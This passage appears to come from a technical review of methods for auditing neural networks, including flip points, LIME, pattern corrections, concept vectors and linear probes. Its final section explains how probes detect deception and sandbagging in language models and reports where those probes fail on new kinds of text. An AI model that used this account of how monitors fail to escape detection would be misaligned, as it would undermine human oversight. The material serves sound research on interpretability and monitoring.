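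In a second, more informative check, Zhuang and colleagues kept the 10% of correlations with the highest average importance and used them to predict the severity of each person's social difficulties. Predicted and actual total scores correlated at 0.18, compared with 0.14 when they used all 19,900 inputs. The correlation also rose for all five subscores, most for motivation, from −0.03 to 0.20. The selection therefore seems to have kept useful information, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The comparison may also be too favourable, because they averaged the importances over the entire dataset, including the people they used to test the predictions.

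An auditor can run x′ through the network to confirm that it is on the boundary. But x′ might not be a possible scan of a real person, because the formula doesn't keep correlations between −1 and 1. The method also requires the owner to have chosen an invertible network.

### Searching for the nearest boundary point

For an ordinary network, an auditor can look for the boundary directly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, call any point on the boundary a flip point. To find the one closest to an input x, they

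minimise ‖x̂ − x‖, subject to p(x̂) = ½,

where p is the probability that the network gives to one of two classes.

The ReLU example shows why a local rule cannot replace the search. Projecting (3, 0.5) onto the boundary of its own region's rule, 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 = 0, gives (2, 1.5), but that point is in another region, where its score is −1.5. The nearest flip point, about (2.62, 1.45), is closer to the input. Reaching it changes x₂ two and a half times as much as x₁, whereas the projection changes both by the same amount.

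The search for the closest flip point may stop at one that is closest only in its own neighbourhood. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used several solvers, which almost always agreed, and took this as good evidence that they had usually found the closest point. Such agreement does not prove that a point is the closest, but anyone can check that it is a flip point by running the network on it. A claim that a certain change would alter a decision is therefore much safer than a claim that no smaller change would.

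They also search over one or a few features while keeping the others fixed. In one test, a network predicted whether people in 10,459 credit records were good or bad risks. For the first person, whom it rated bad, no single feature could change the result, and only 29 of the 190 possible pairs could. The nearest flip point with whole-number counts combined five changes. One of them reduced the months since the person's last late payment from two to zero, so a more recent late payment would have helped. An auditor should note this result, which the paper doesn't comment on.

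Other faults were more obvious. A second network, trained on the 30,000 credit card records that Ustun and colleagues had used, was right 81.8% of the time. It predicted that a 24-year-old woman with a bill of $3,913 would default. Reducing the bill to zero did not change the prediction. If only the bill changed, it had to reach −$2,310,000 before the prediction did. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that nobody can default on a bill of zero, but the training data had no examples from which the network could learn this. The fault was not apparent from the network's accuracy on test data, which was good.

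A third network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave a probability of 0.9989 that a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade earned less. Changing his race moved this probability by at most 0.0007. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then searched for the nearest flip point with his education held fixed. The flip point had an age of 41.9, a working week of 44.3 hours, and a different job and marital status. With his race changed to Asian, the same search gave an age of 32.4 and a working week of 42.4 hours. The change in probability was a poor guide to the effect of race because the sigmoid curve is so flat near 1. A fall from 0.9989 to 0.9982 would reduce the odds from about 908 to 555, or by almost 40%.

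Flip points can also show how a network treats a group. Among women in this dataset who were born in Mexico, 40% had a male nearest flip point, while less than 1% of the men had a female one. The auditor may conclude that, for these women, the shortest route across the boundary often includes a change of sex. The frequency depends on how the distance weights a change of sex against, say, an extra year of school, and the paper leaves that choice to the user.

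Overlapping features caused the same trouble as they do in linear rules. In the first credit dataset, three of the 23 features were nearly combinations of the others. A network trained on all 23 was most sensitive to those three. Dropping them raised its accuracy on new records from 70.79% to 72.90%.

*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) describes how developers can use flip points to move a network's boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary removed 70% of the people under 35 from a training set for credit card defaults, which made age the third most influential feature. They then added flip points that differed from the original people in age, gave them the same labels as those people, and retrained the network. Age fell to eleventh place, and accuracy stayed about the same.

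### Fitting a local rule

LIME, the method that fits a small linear rule around one input, needs only the ability to submit inputs and see the scores. For a photograph, it first divides the picture into patches called superpixels. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches replaced by a neutral colour, and runs the classifier on all of them. If mₖ lists which patches copy k keeps (1) or loses (0), and f(xₖ) is the classifier's output for that copy, LIME finds the patch weights v that

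minimise Σₖ πₖ (f(xₖ) − v·mₖ)² + λ‖v‖²,

where πₖ is larger for copies that resemble the original more closely.

The result is sometimes a poor approximation. When Chu and colleagues compared LIME's fitted rules with their network for coats and pullovers, the predictions differed greatly, and some of LIME's "probabilities" were below 0 or above 1. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), also by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, reports that boundaries can be strongly curved even close to an input, which makes a fitted flat boundary unreliable. An auditor can test the approximation by making new altered copies of the input and checking whether the fitted rule predicts the classifier's outputs on them.

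Even a perfect fit would not solve the suppressor problem, because LIME changes the patches independently and so ignores which patches vary together in real data.

### Patterns inside a network

For a linear rule, the pattern removes a suppressor by measuring how each feature varies with the score. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks by treating every unit as a small linear rule with its own pattern. With ReLU, a unit only has to cancel noise for the inputs that switch it on, so they compute a pattern for those inputs alone:

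a₊ = c / (w·c), with c = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y].

Here x is the unit's input, y is its weighted sum, E is an average over all inputs, and E₊ is an average over the inputs that activate the unit. PatternNet works back through the layers from the network's output as if computing slopes, but uses a₊ in place of each unit's weights. PatternAttribution does the same, but multiplies each weight by the matching entry of a₊ instead of replacing it.

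They tested this on VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear rule could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights were hardly better than those based on random directions, while estimates based on the patterns were much better throughout. They then replaced 9 × 9 pixel patches with their average colour, starting with those rated most important. The network's confidence fell fastest when they used PatternAttribution's ratings. Ratings based on ordinary patterns, which ignore whether a unit is on, did worse than ratings based on the weights.

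The correction is exact for a linear network if there is enough data to estimate the covariances. In a deep network, it corrects each unit separately and adds up the results, with no guarantee for the network as a whole. The patch test can't provide that guarantee because it is a form of pixel flipping, which also assigns importance to suppressors.

### Correcting a fitted rule

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply the pattern to the fitted rule instead. Their method, PatternLocal, first runs LIME or a similar method to get local weights w. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and computes

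a = Cov(x, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ),

where a positive λ shrinks the result to make it more stable.

Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, all with a variance of 1 here. The classifier sees x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the right answer is yes if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign gives the answer. At s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the slopes of this product are 1, 2 and 1, so a local linear explanation gives the suppressor x₃ the same weight as x₁. Over the whole dataset, the covariances of the three features with that explanation, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, are 1, 2 and 0, so the suppressor gets no weight.

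Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. Close to one input, the correlations between features weaken. If the neighbours are selected using a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of 1, the three covariances become 0.58, 0.92 and 0.17, so x₃ gets some credit again. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches LIME's original weights. The auditor therefore has to balance removing suppressors against describing the classifier near this input.

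On artificial 64 × 64 images with known shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other methods in most of the nonlinear tests. The exception was a test with shapes that moved and rotated in smooth noise, where simple edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors don't use the classifier at all, so a high score on this kind of test can show that a method finds the object without showing that it explains the decision.

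A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the average distance the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance, and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The "top only" columns count only areas with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, all areas | Distance, top only | Outside lesions, all areas | Outside lesions, top only |
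|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

PatternLocal improves on LIME, but it beats integrated gradients only on distance, and only when the weaker areas are left out. Even then, most of the importance it assigns falls outside the lesions, partly because superpixels do not follow their outlines. Integrated gradients assigned less importance there on average, but its results varied enormously between scans.

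PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up with each other, which brain scans do but holiday photographs don't. In both tests, Gjølbye and colleagues chose settings such as the neighbourhood size by comparing the maps with the true locations on a separate set of images. An auditor of a real classifier doesn't know the true locations, so the method may do worse in practice.

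## Directions that stand for human concepts

A map of important pixels shows which parts of a photograph influenced a network's output, but not whether the network responded to a colour, a texture or an object. An auditor who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes needs to test for stripes specifically. Concept bottlenecks allow this, but only in networks built or rebuilt around a list of concepts. With an ordinary network, the auditor can instead collect examples of a concept and look for the direction in activation space that corresponds to it.

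### From examples to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for finding a concept's direction. To get a vector for stripes, the auditor collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weight vector v, called the concept vector, points to the striped side of the decision boundary, so the projection v·h of a new photograph's activations h tends to be higher for photographs of striped things.

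An auditor can choose a concept that isn't one of the network's classes and use examples from outside its training data. In one test, 30 image-search pictures per concept were enough to find that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than any other concept tested.

The auditor names a vector after the concept its examples are meant to show, but the examples may have something else in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a vector made from pictures of CEOs, the top three all showed pinstripes. Ranking new pictures by a vector is an easy check on what it responds to.

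Even two random sets of photographs produce a vector, so an auditor should also check the classifier's accuracy on new examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) made vectors for signs that doctors look for in melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as the negative examples, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. For concepts with no medical meaning, such as a ruler in the picture, accuracy was 80% to 90%. A vector from a classifier with low accuracy is a bad basis for conclusions about the concept, because the network may not represent the concept in that layer or the examples may be poor.

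### Testing whether a class depends on the concept

An accurate classifier shows that striped things have different activations, but the network might ignore the difference when it scores zebras. The second half of the method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly along v. If g(h) is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations, the directional derivative is

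S = lim (g(h + εv) − g(h)) / ε = ∇g(h)·v, as ε goes to 0,

where ∇g(h) lists the slope of the score for each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

The small ReLU network from the previous section can serve as an example if x₁ and x₂ are now the activations of some layer. When x₁ is greater than x₂, the slopes of its score are (2, −2) if x₂ is at most 1 and (2, −5) if x₂ is higher. For the concept vector v = (0.8, 0.6), S is 0.4 in the first region and −1.4 in the second. If seven of a class's ten examples lie in the first region and three in the second, the TCAV score is 0.7, which suggests that the concept favours the class, but the average of S is −0.14. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S for each example, although Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead.

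In the last layer before the class scores, the slopes of the zebra score are the zebra weights w, which are the same for every photograph. The TCAV score in that layer for a concept vector v is therefore 1 if w·v is positive, however small, and 0 otherwise.

To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With so many runs, an average very close to 0.5 can pass, so the test shows that an effect is repeatable but not that it is large.

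A TCAV test for zebras compared stripes with dots and mesh patterns, using the competing textures as negative examples. In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, dots got a high TCAV score for zebras, but that result failed the significance test. Among the concept vectors that passed, stripes were always the most important. The method also linked red to fire engines and, more worryingly, women to aprons, although the network had no class for gender.

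These results are plausible, but that is weak evidence that TCAV works, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could check its scores independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each had relied on the image. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less accurate captions relied more on the image and had higher TCAV scores for it. Kim and colleagues also showed pixel maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

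TCAV can also suggest why a network makes a mistake. One network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often gave mild cases a 2 instead of a 1. For grade 1 photographs, the TCAV score was high for a type of damage that is more common at grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give that damage less weight in mild cases.

### Layers, samples and correlated concepts

A concept has a separate vector in every layer, and the vectors can lead to opposite conclusions. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The concept classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so poor accuracy can't explain the difference.

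The researchers then tested 16 concepts and six classes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In 14% of the concept-class pairs, at least a quarter of the layers showed influence of the opposite sign from the rest. This includes the 2.1% of pairs in which the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence. The researchers also proved that steps along two layers' vectors can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between those layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition. An auditor should therefore test several layers and report the results for all of them, because the choice of a single layer could determine the finding.

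The random photographs are another source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove under mild assumptions that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments with images, text and tables agree with this result. But the TCAV score often stops becoming more stable beyond a certain N.

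Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this variation between runs to inputs for which S is almost zero. Suppose 20% of zebra photographs have slopes perpendicular to the vector that unlimited data would produce. The sign of S for these photographs depends entirely on the small error in the actual vector, so the TCAV score can differ by up to 0.2 between runs, however large N is. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation. They recommend many runs with modestly sized random sets for a stable TCAV score, and one large set for a stable vector.

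More data can't solve the problem of concepts that occur together. Nicolson and colleagues made a version of their artificial pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which is defined without colour. The researchers consider this score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably didn't use red. But a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise triangles of every other colour. An auditor can't tell from the vector which explanation is right, but could find out by showing the network red squares.

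Concepts that exclude each other tend to have opposing vectors. In pictures where each shape has only one colour, the vector for "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green". In image networks, a vector may also depend on where the concept appears. When all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, the resulting vector mainly represented stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues use this to test whether a network treats the same concept differently in different parts of a picture.

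### The difference of two averages

The classifier's weights are a filter, so they may give weight to a suppressor. TCAV nevertheless assumes that moving the activations along these weights makes the picture more striped. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) instead use a pattern, which they compute by dividing each activation's covariance with the concept label by the label's variance.

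Suppose the label is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, and a share p of the examples have the concept. If m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of the two groups, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) and the variance of the label is p(1 − p). The concept vector is therefore

a = m₁ − m₀,

the difference between the two averages. Nobody has to train a classifier to compute it.

The earlier example with a signal s and a disturbance d shows why the choice matters. The activations are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the concept is present when s is 1 and absent when s is −1. A support vector machine gives a vector in the direction (1, −1), while the difference of averages is (2, 0). Suppose the score for some class is x₂, which does not depend on s. Its derivative along (1, −1) is −1 for every input, so TCAV would indicate that the concept always lowers the class score. The derivative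 along (2, 0) is 0, which is correct.

Pahde and colleagues compared the pattern with the classifier's weights on three sets of pictures in which they could add or remove a concept: timestamps on photographs of skin, extra brightness in x-rays of hands, and body parts of artificial birds. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, the pattern was closer than the weights to the actual change in activations when they added the concept. This result is nearly guaranteed if researchers add the concept to randomly chosen pictures, because the average change is itself a difference of averages. As expected, the weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

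In a more practical test, the researchers tried to make networks stop using the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They trained the networks further with a penalty on the squared derivative along the concept vector. In VGG16, the share of relevance on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% when the concept vector was the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% when it came from classifiers' weights.

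In another network, ResNet-18, using the pattern raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while accuracy with classifiers' weights was at most 60%. But using the pattern also lowered accuracy on pictures without timestamps from 84% to 76%, while accuracy with classifiers' weights stayed at or above 82%. Using the pattern may have removed some useful information along with the timestamp.

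Correlated concepts are a likely cause of such losses. Suppose d has the same sign as s in three quarters of the examples. The average activations (x₁, x₂) are then (1.5, 0.5) with the concept and (−1.5, −0.5) without it. Their difference is (3, 1), although changing s alone would still change the activations by (2, 0). For the class score x₂, the derivative along this difference is now 1, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the concept favours the class. The difference of averages removes only disturbances that are uncorrelated with the concept in the examples.

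Wenkmann and Garreau also favour the difference of averages because it gives the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. Unlike Pahde and colleagues, they found that different methods produce very similar vectors. The strength of the penalty may explain part of this disagreement, since a very strong squared penalty pushes the weights of a logistic regression towards the difference of averages.

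### Splitting a class's weights into concepts

TCAV tests one concept at a time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, instead write the last layer's weight vector for a class as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder:

w = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ + r.

They choose the coefficients s₁, …, sₙ to make the remainder r as short as possible. Multiplying both sides by a picture's activations h splits the class score into contributions:

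w·h = s₁(c₁·h) + s₂(c₂·h) + … + sₙ(cₙ·h) + r·h.

Each c·h is the reading for one concept, and r·h is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. (The constant is added separately.)

The concept vectors come from 660 classifiers for objects and their parts, trained on about 30,000 labelled images. For each class, the method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that shortens the remainder most while keeping every coefficient positive. Zhou and colleagues exclude negative coefficients because people find it harder to understand the absence of a concept than its presence.

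For one photograph of a topiary garden, hedges contributed 21% of the score, palms 8% and tails 7%, while the remainder contributed 46%. In another case, VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, but the contributing concepts included an aeroplane. To investigate, an auditor could test the network on crosswalks with and without similar shapes nearby.

Across the scene classes of a ResNet-50, the remainder averaged 65.9%, so the named concepts left out most of the classifier's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast list of concepts might not eliminate the remainder, because networks may use visual features that people have no word for. A small remainder wouldn't prove that the names are right either, because if coefficients can have any sign, any 2,048 linearly independent vectors can exactly reproduce a weight vector with 2,048 entries, whatever their names.

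### Two correct numbers for one concept

Concept vectors are rarely perpendicular to each other, and this creates a trap. Take the class weights w = (1, 1) and the concept vectors c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. Projecting w onto each one separately gives

w·c₁ = 1 and w·c₂ = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

Both concepts seem to favour the class, but in the joint decomposition w = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂, c₁ seems to count against it because its coefficient is negative. The second entries require 0.6s₂ = 1, so s₂ = 5/3. The first entries then require s₁ + 0.8 × 5/3 = 1, so s₁ = −1/3.

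Both results are correct. A step of length 1 along c₁ raises the reading for c₁ by 1 and the reading for c₂ by 0.8, because the vectors overlap. The score therefore changes by −1/3 + 0.8 × 5/3 = 1. The coefficient of −1/3 is the change in score when a step raises the reading for c₁ by 1 and leaves the reading for c₂ unchanged. In this example, the only such step is (1, −4/3), which changes the score by 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

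| Question | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the score change after a step of length 1 along this vector? | 1 | 1.4 |
| How much does it change if this reading rises by 1 and the other stays the same? | −1/3 | 5/3 |
| What coefficient does the method with only positive coefficients give? | none | 1.4 |

The last row comes from adding concepts one at a time. Using c₂ alone leaves a remainder of length 0.2, compared with 1 for c₁ alone, so the method adds c₂ first. Adding c₁ would then shorten the remainder only with a negative coefficient, so the method leaves it out. An auditor reading this list would not learn that a step along c₁ raises the score.

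Only the joint coefficients split a score correctly. For the activations h = (2, 1), the readings are 2 and 2.2, and the score is 3. The joint coefficients give contributions of −2/3 and 11/3, which add up to 3. Multiplying the readings by the separate projections gives 2 and 3.08, which add up to 5.08, because this counts the overlap between c₁ and c₂ twice. However, the joint coefficients depend on which other concepts are on the list. The coefficient of c₁ drops from 1 to −1/3 when c₂ is added, while the projection onto c₁ stays at 1.

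The right choice between the projection and the joint coefficient also depends on how the auditor made the vectors. If c₁ is a pattern, meaning that the concept's presence adds c₁ to the activations, the projection shows how that presence changes the score. If c₁ is a classifier's weight vector, it is used to measure the concept from the activations, and the joint coefficient shows how the score depends on that measurement. Zhou and colleagues use classifiers' weights with a joint decomposition, which suits vectors of this kind. The original version of TCAV takes a step along a classifier's weights as if they were a pattern, a mismatch that Pahde and colleagues criticise.

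### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods assume that a concept has a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of research into how networks work internally. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 447 new papers used the term in 2025, many only to justify their methods.

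The strong form of the hypothesis is that every concept a network uses has a direction, while the weak form is that only some do. The survey lists several counterexamples to the strong form, including some language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and others that arrange numbers in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as almost certainly false for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but describes the evidence for many individual directions as abundant.

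The weak form is difficult to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't rule out directions for others. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset a claim covers. They show why the definition matters with a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were right only 62% to 75% of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% accuracy when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. An auditor who fails to find a direction for a concept may have defined it in a way that doesn't match how the network represents it.

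Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of transformers forces them to represent some information as directions. Several parts of a transformer, including the last layer and the step that passes information between words, read activations h linearly, by computing w·h for some weights w. If such a part must produce the same output for two texts, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information it uses must therefore lie along w in every text.

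The argument is sound, but it covers only concepts that a linear part of the model can already read. Transformers also contain nonlinear layers, which can use information arranged in other ways. Saurez and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that learned division in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. They replaced its linear last layer with a nonlinear one. The network was right about 95% of the time, but a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20% accuracy. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear classifier succeeded.

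The circle can be a success for linear methods here even though the survey counts circles as counterexamples. A linear classifier can pick out Monday or Thursday because each point on a circle is the furthest out in some direction. But no single direction can represent the day of the week, because the ends of a line are far apart and Sunday is next to Monday. So even if an auditor has an accurate vector for "Monday", a longer step along it won't lead to Tuesday.

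### Directions that the network does not use

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, object that a direction can separate two groups of inputs perfectly without affecting the network's output. A later layer may give the difference zero weight, or a ReLU may set both groups' values to 0. They call such directions spurious, and prove that linear separation in some layer is necessary but not sufficient for a ReLU network to treat two groups as distinct features.

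This is a strong objection to relying on a classifier's accuracy alone. It applies less to TCAV, because the derivative along a direction that later layers don't use is zero. But the auditor's vector may differ slightly from the unused direction and overlap with one that the network does use. The derivative is then not zero, and because TCAV counts only signs, a slight overlap can produce a score of 0 or 1. TCAV can also miss a direction that the network uses. If a ReLU is off for an input, the derivative can be zero even though a larger step would switch the unit on and change the output.

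Walker and colleagues propose looking for directions among the network's slopes instead of its activations. For each input, they compute the slope of every output with respect to each activation and add up the slopes over all outputs to get a vector they call a centroid. They tested this on pictures of clothes, coloured so that the colour predicted the type of clothing to varying degrees, and report that centroids were less likely than activations to reveal a spurious colour feature. However, if a step raises the score for shirts and lowers the score for coats by the same amount, the two slopes cancel out in the centroid, even though that step can change the network's answer from coat to shirt.

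## Linear probes on language models

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a network's activations. A concept vector is often the weight vector of such a probe. Companies and auditors also use probes for their predictions alone, for example to detect deception while a language model is writing. This takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum. But a probe is itself a learned linear rule, with thousands of weights on unnamed features, so anyone who relies on one has to audit it too.

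### Training and checking a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a vector of activations h for every token. To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations of one layer and fit a rule with the score w·h + b. They usually fit it by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first had each model reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activations of one reasoning token at a time into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They trained the probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer.

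Tokens from the same chain of reasoning have similar activations, so testing a probe on a chain it was trained on would overstate its performance. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. They chose the strength of the penalty without using the test group. They measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

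They also tested whether the probes were just recognising a token's position, since copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often. They shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position and trained new probes, which could predict the labels only from position. These reached an AUROC of 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the original result.

Another useful control is to train probes on a network with random weights. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks as probes to predict whether a step in a mathematical solution could be removed without preventing the right answer. The probes were right about 80% of the time or more. Probes trained on the activations of a random network did worse, but still better than chance. Even a random network's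 activations contain some information about the words it receives, so a probe's accuracy can partly reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

### From token scores to an alarm

A probe scores every token, but an auditor usually wants one score for the whole response. The simplest way to get one is to average the token scores. With a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result. Averaging works well for a property that runs through the whole response, but it dilutes high scores from a short passage. If 20 tokens score 5 and all others score 0, the average is 1 in a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 in a response of 10,000.

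Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms in long texts. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. About 1% of harmless responses with 100 tokens would then trigger an alarm, compared with 63% of those with 10,000 tokens.

To set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, the auditor scores many harmless responses and picks the score that only that share of them exceeds. With 10,000 responses and a rate of 1%, the threshold is near the 100th highest score. For a rate of 0.01%, it would depend on the single highest score, so the auditor would need far more responses. The false-alarm rate holds only for text that resembles these responses.

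When deception is rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million responses are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive.

### Probes for deception and misuse

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, set a threshold in this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Its probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in tests such as one where the model conceals insider trading, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. Apollo still considered this insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

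Google DeepMind runs probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse. Its *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes for detecting help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New ways of combining information from the tokens improved performance on long inputs, but handling other kinds of change also required more varied training data.

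Yoo and Skapars (2026) show in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* how much a probe's performance can drop on new kinds of text. They trained a probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using responses to role-playing scenarios from Apollo's study. They then tested it on three other datasets from that study. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

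The AUROC alone does not determine how many cases a probe catches at a given false-alarm rate. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, these three values correspond to catching about 24%, 6% and 3% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Apollo's study got much better results, but it used a larger model and partly different training, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap.

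Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95, even when Yoo and Skapars restricted them to 100 directions found in the role-playing data. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong weights for reading it.

### The weights depend on the fitting

For each of their 150 probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights, the pattern, and the difference between the two groups' average activations. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of averages was 0.99 in both models. Between the weights and the pattern, it was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

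The value of 0.99 is expected because the two vectors coincide exactly under least squares, and logistic regression often comes close. The low cosines are more informative because they show that most of a probe's weight vector does not point along the difference between the two groups. The exact values depend on the units of the activations.

The weights also varied more between fits than the pattern did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for the weights in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, but 0.99 for the pattern. The five versions still performed about equally well. An auditor who finds a large weight on one activation should therefore refit the probe on other examples before drawing conclusions from it.

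### Why quiet directions get large weights

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain one way fitting can distort a probe. They study probes fitted to predict a number f, such as a year of birth, by minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. This is ordinary least squares when λ = 0 and ridge regression when λ is positive.

Their derivation describes the activations by principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with each other. Because of this, the fit splits into a separate problem for each direction. If zⱼ is the position of example j along one direction and everything is measured from its average, the best weight w minimises

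Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = cov / (variance + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a probe can put a large weight on a direction along which the activations hardly vary, even if that direction is unrelated to the target. The weight is the direction's sample covariance with the target divided by its variance. By chance, the sample covariance is not exactly zero. Its size is typically about σ_v·σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the direction and the target, and n is the sample size. Dividing this by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks.

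For example, take 10,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, one informative direction and one quiet, unrelated direction:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
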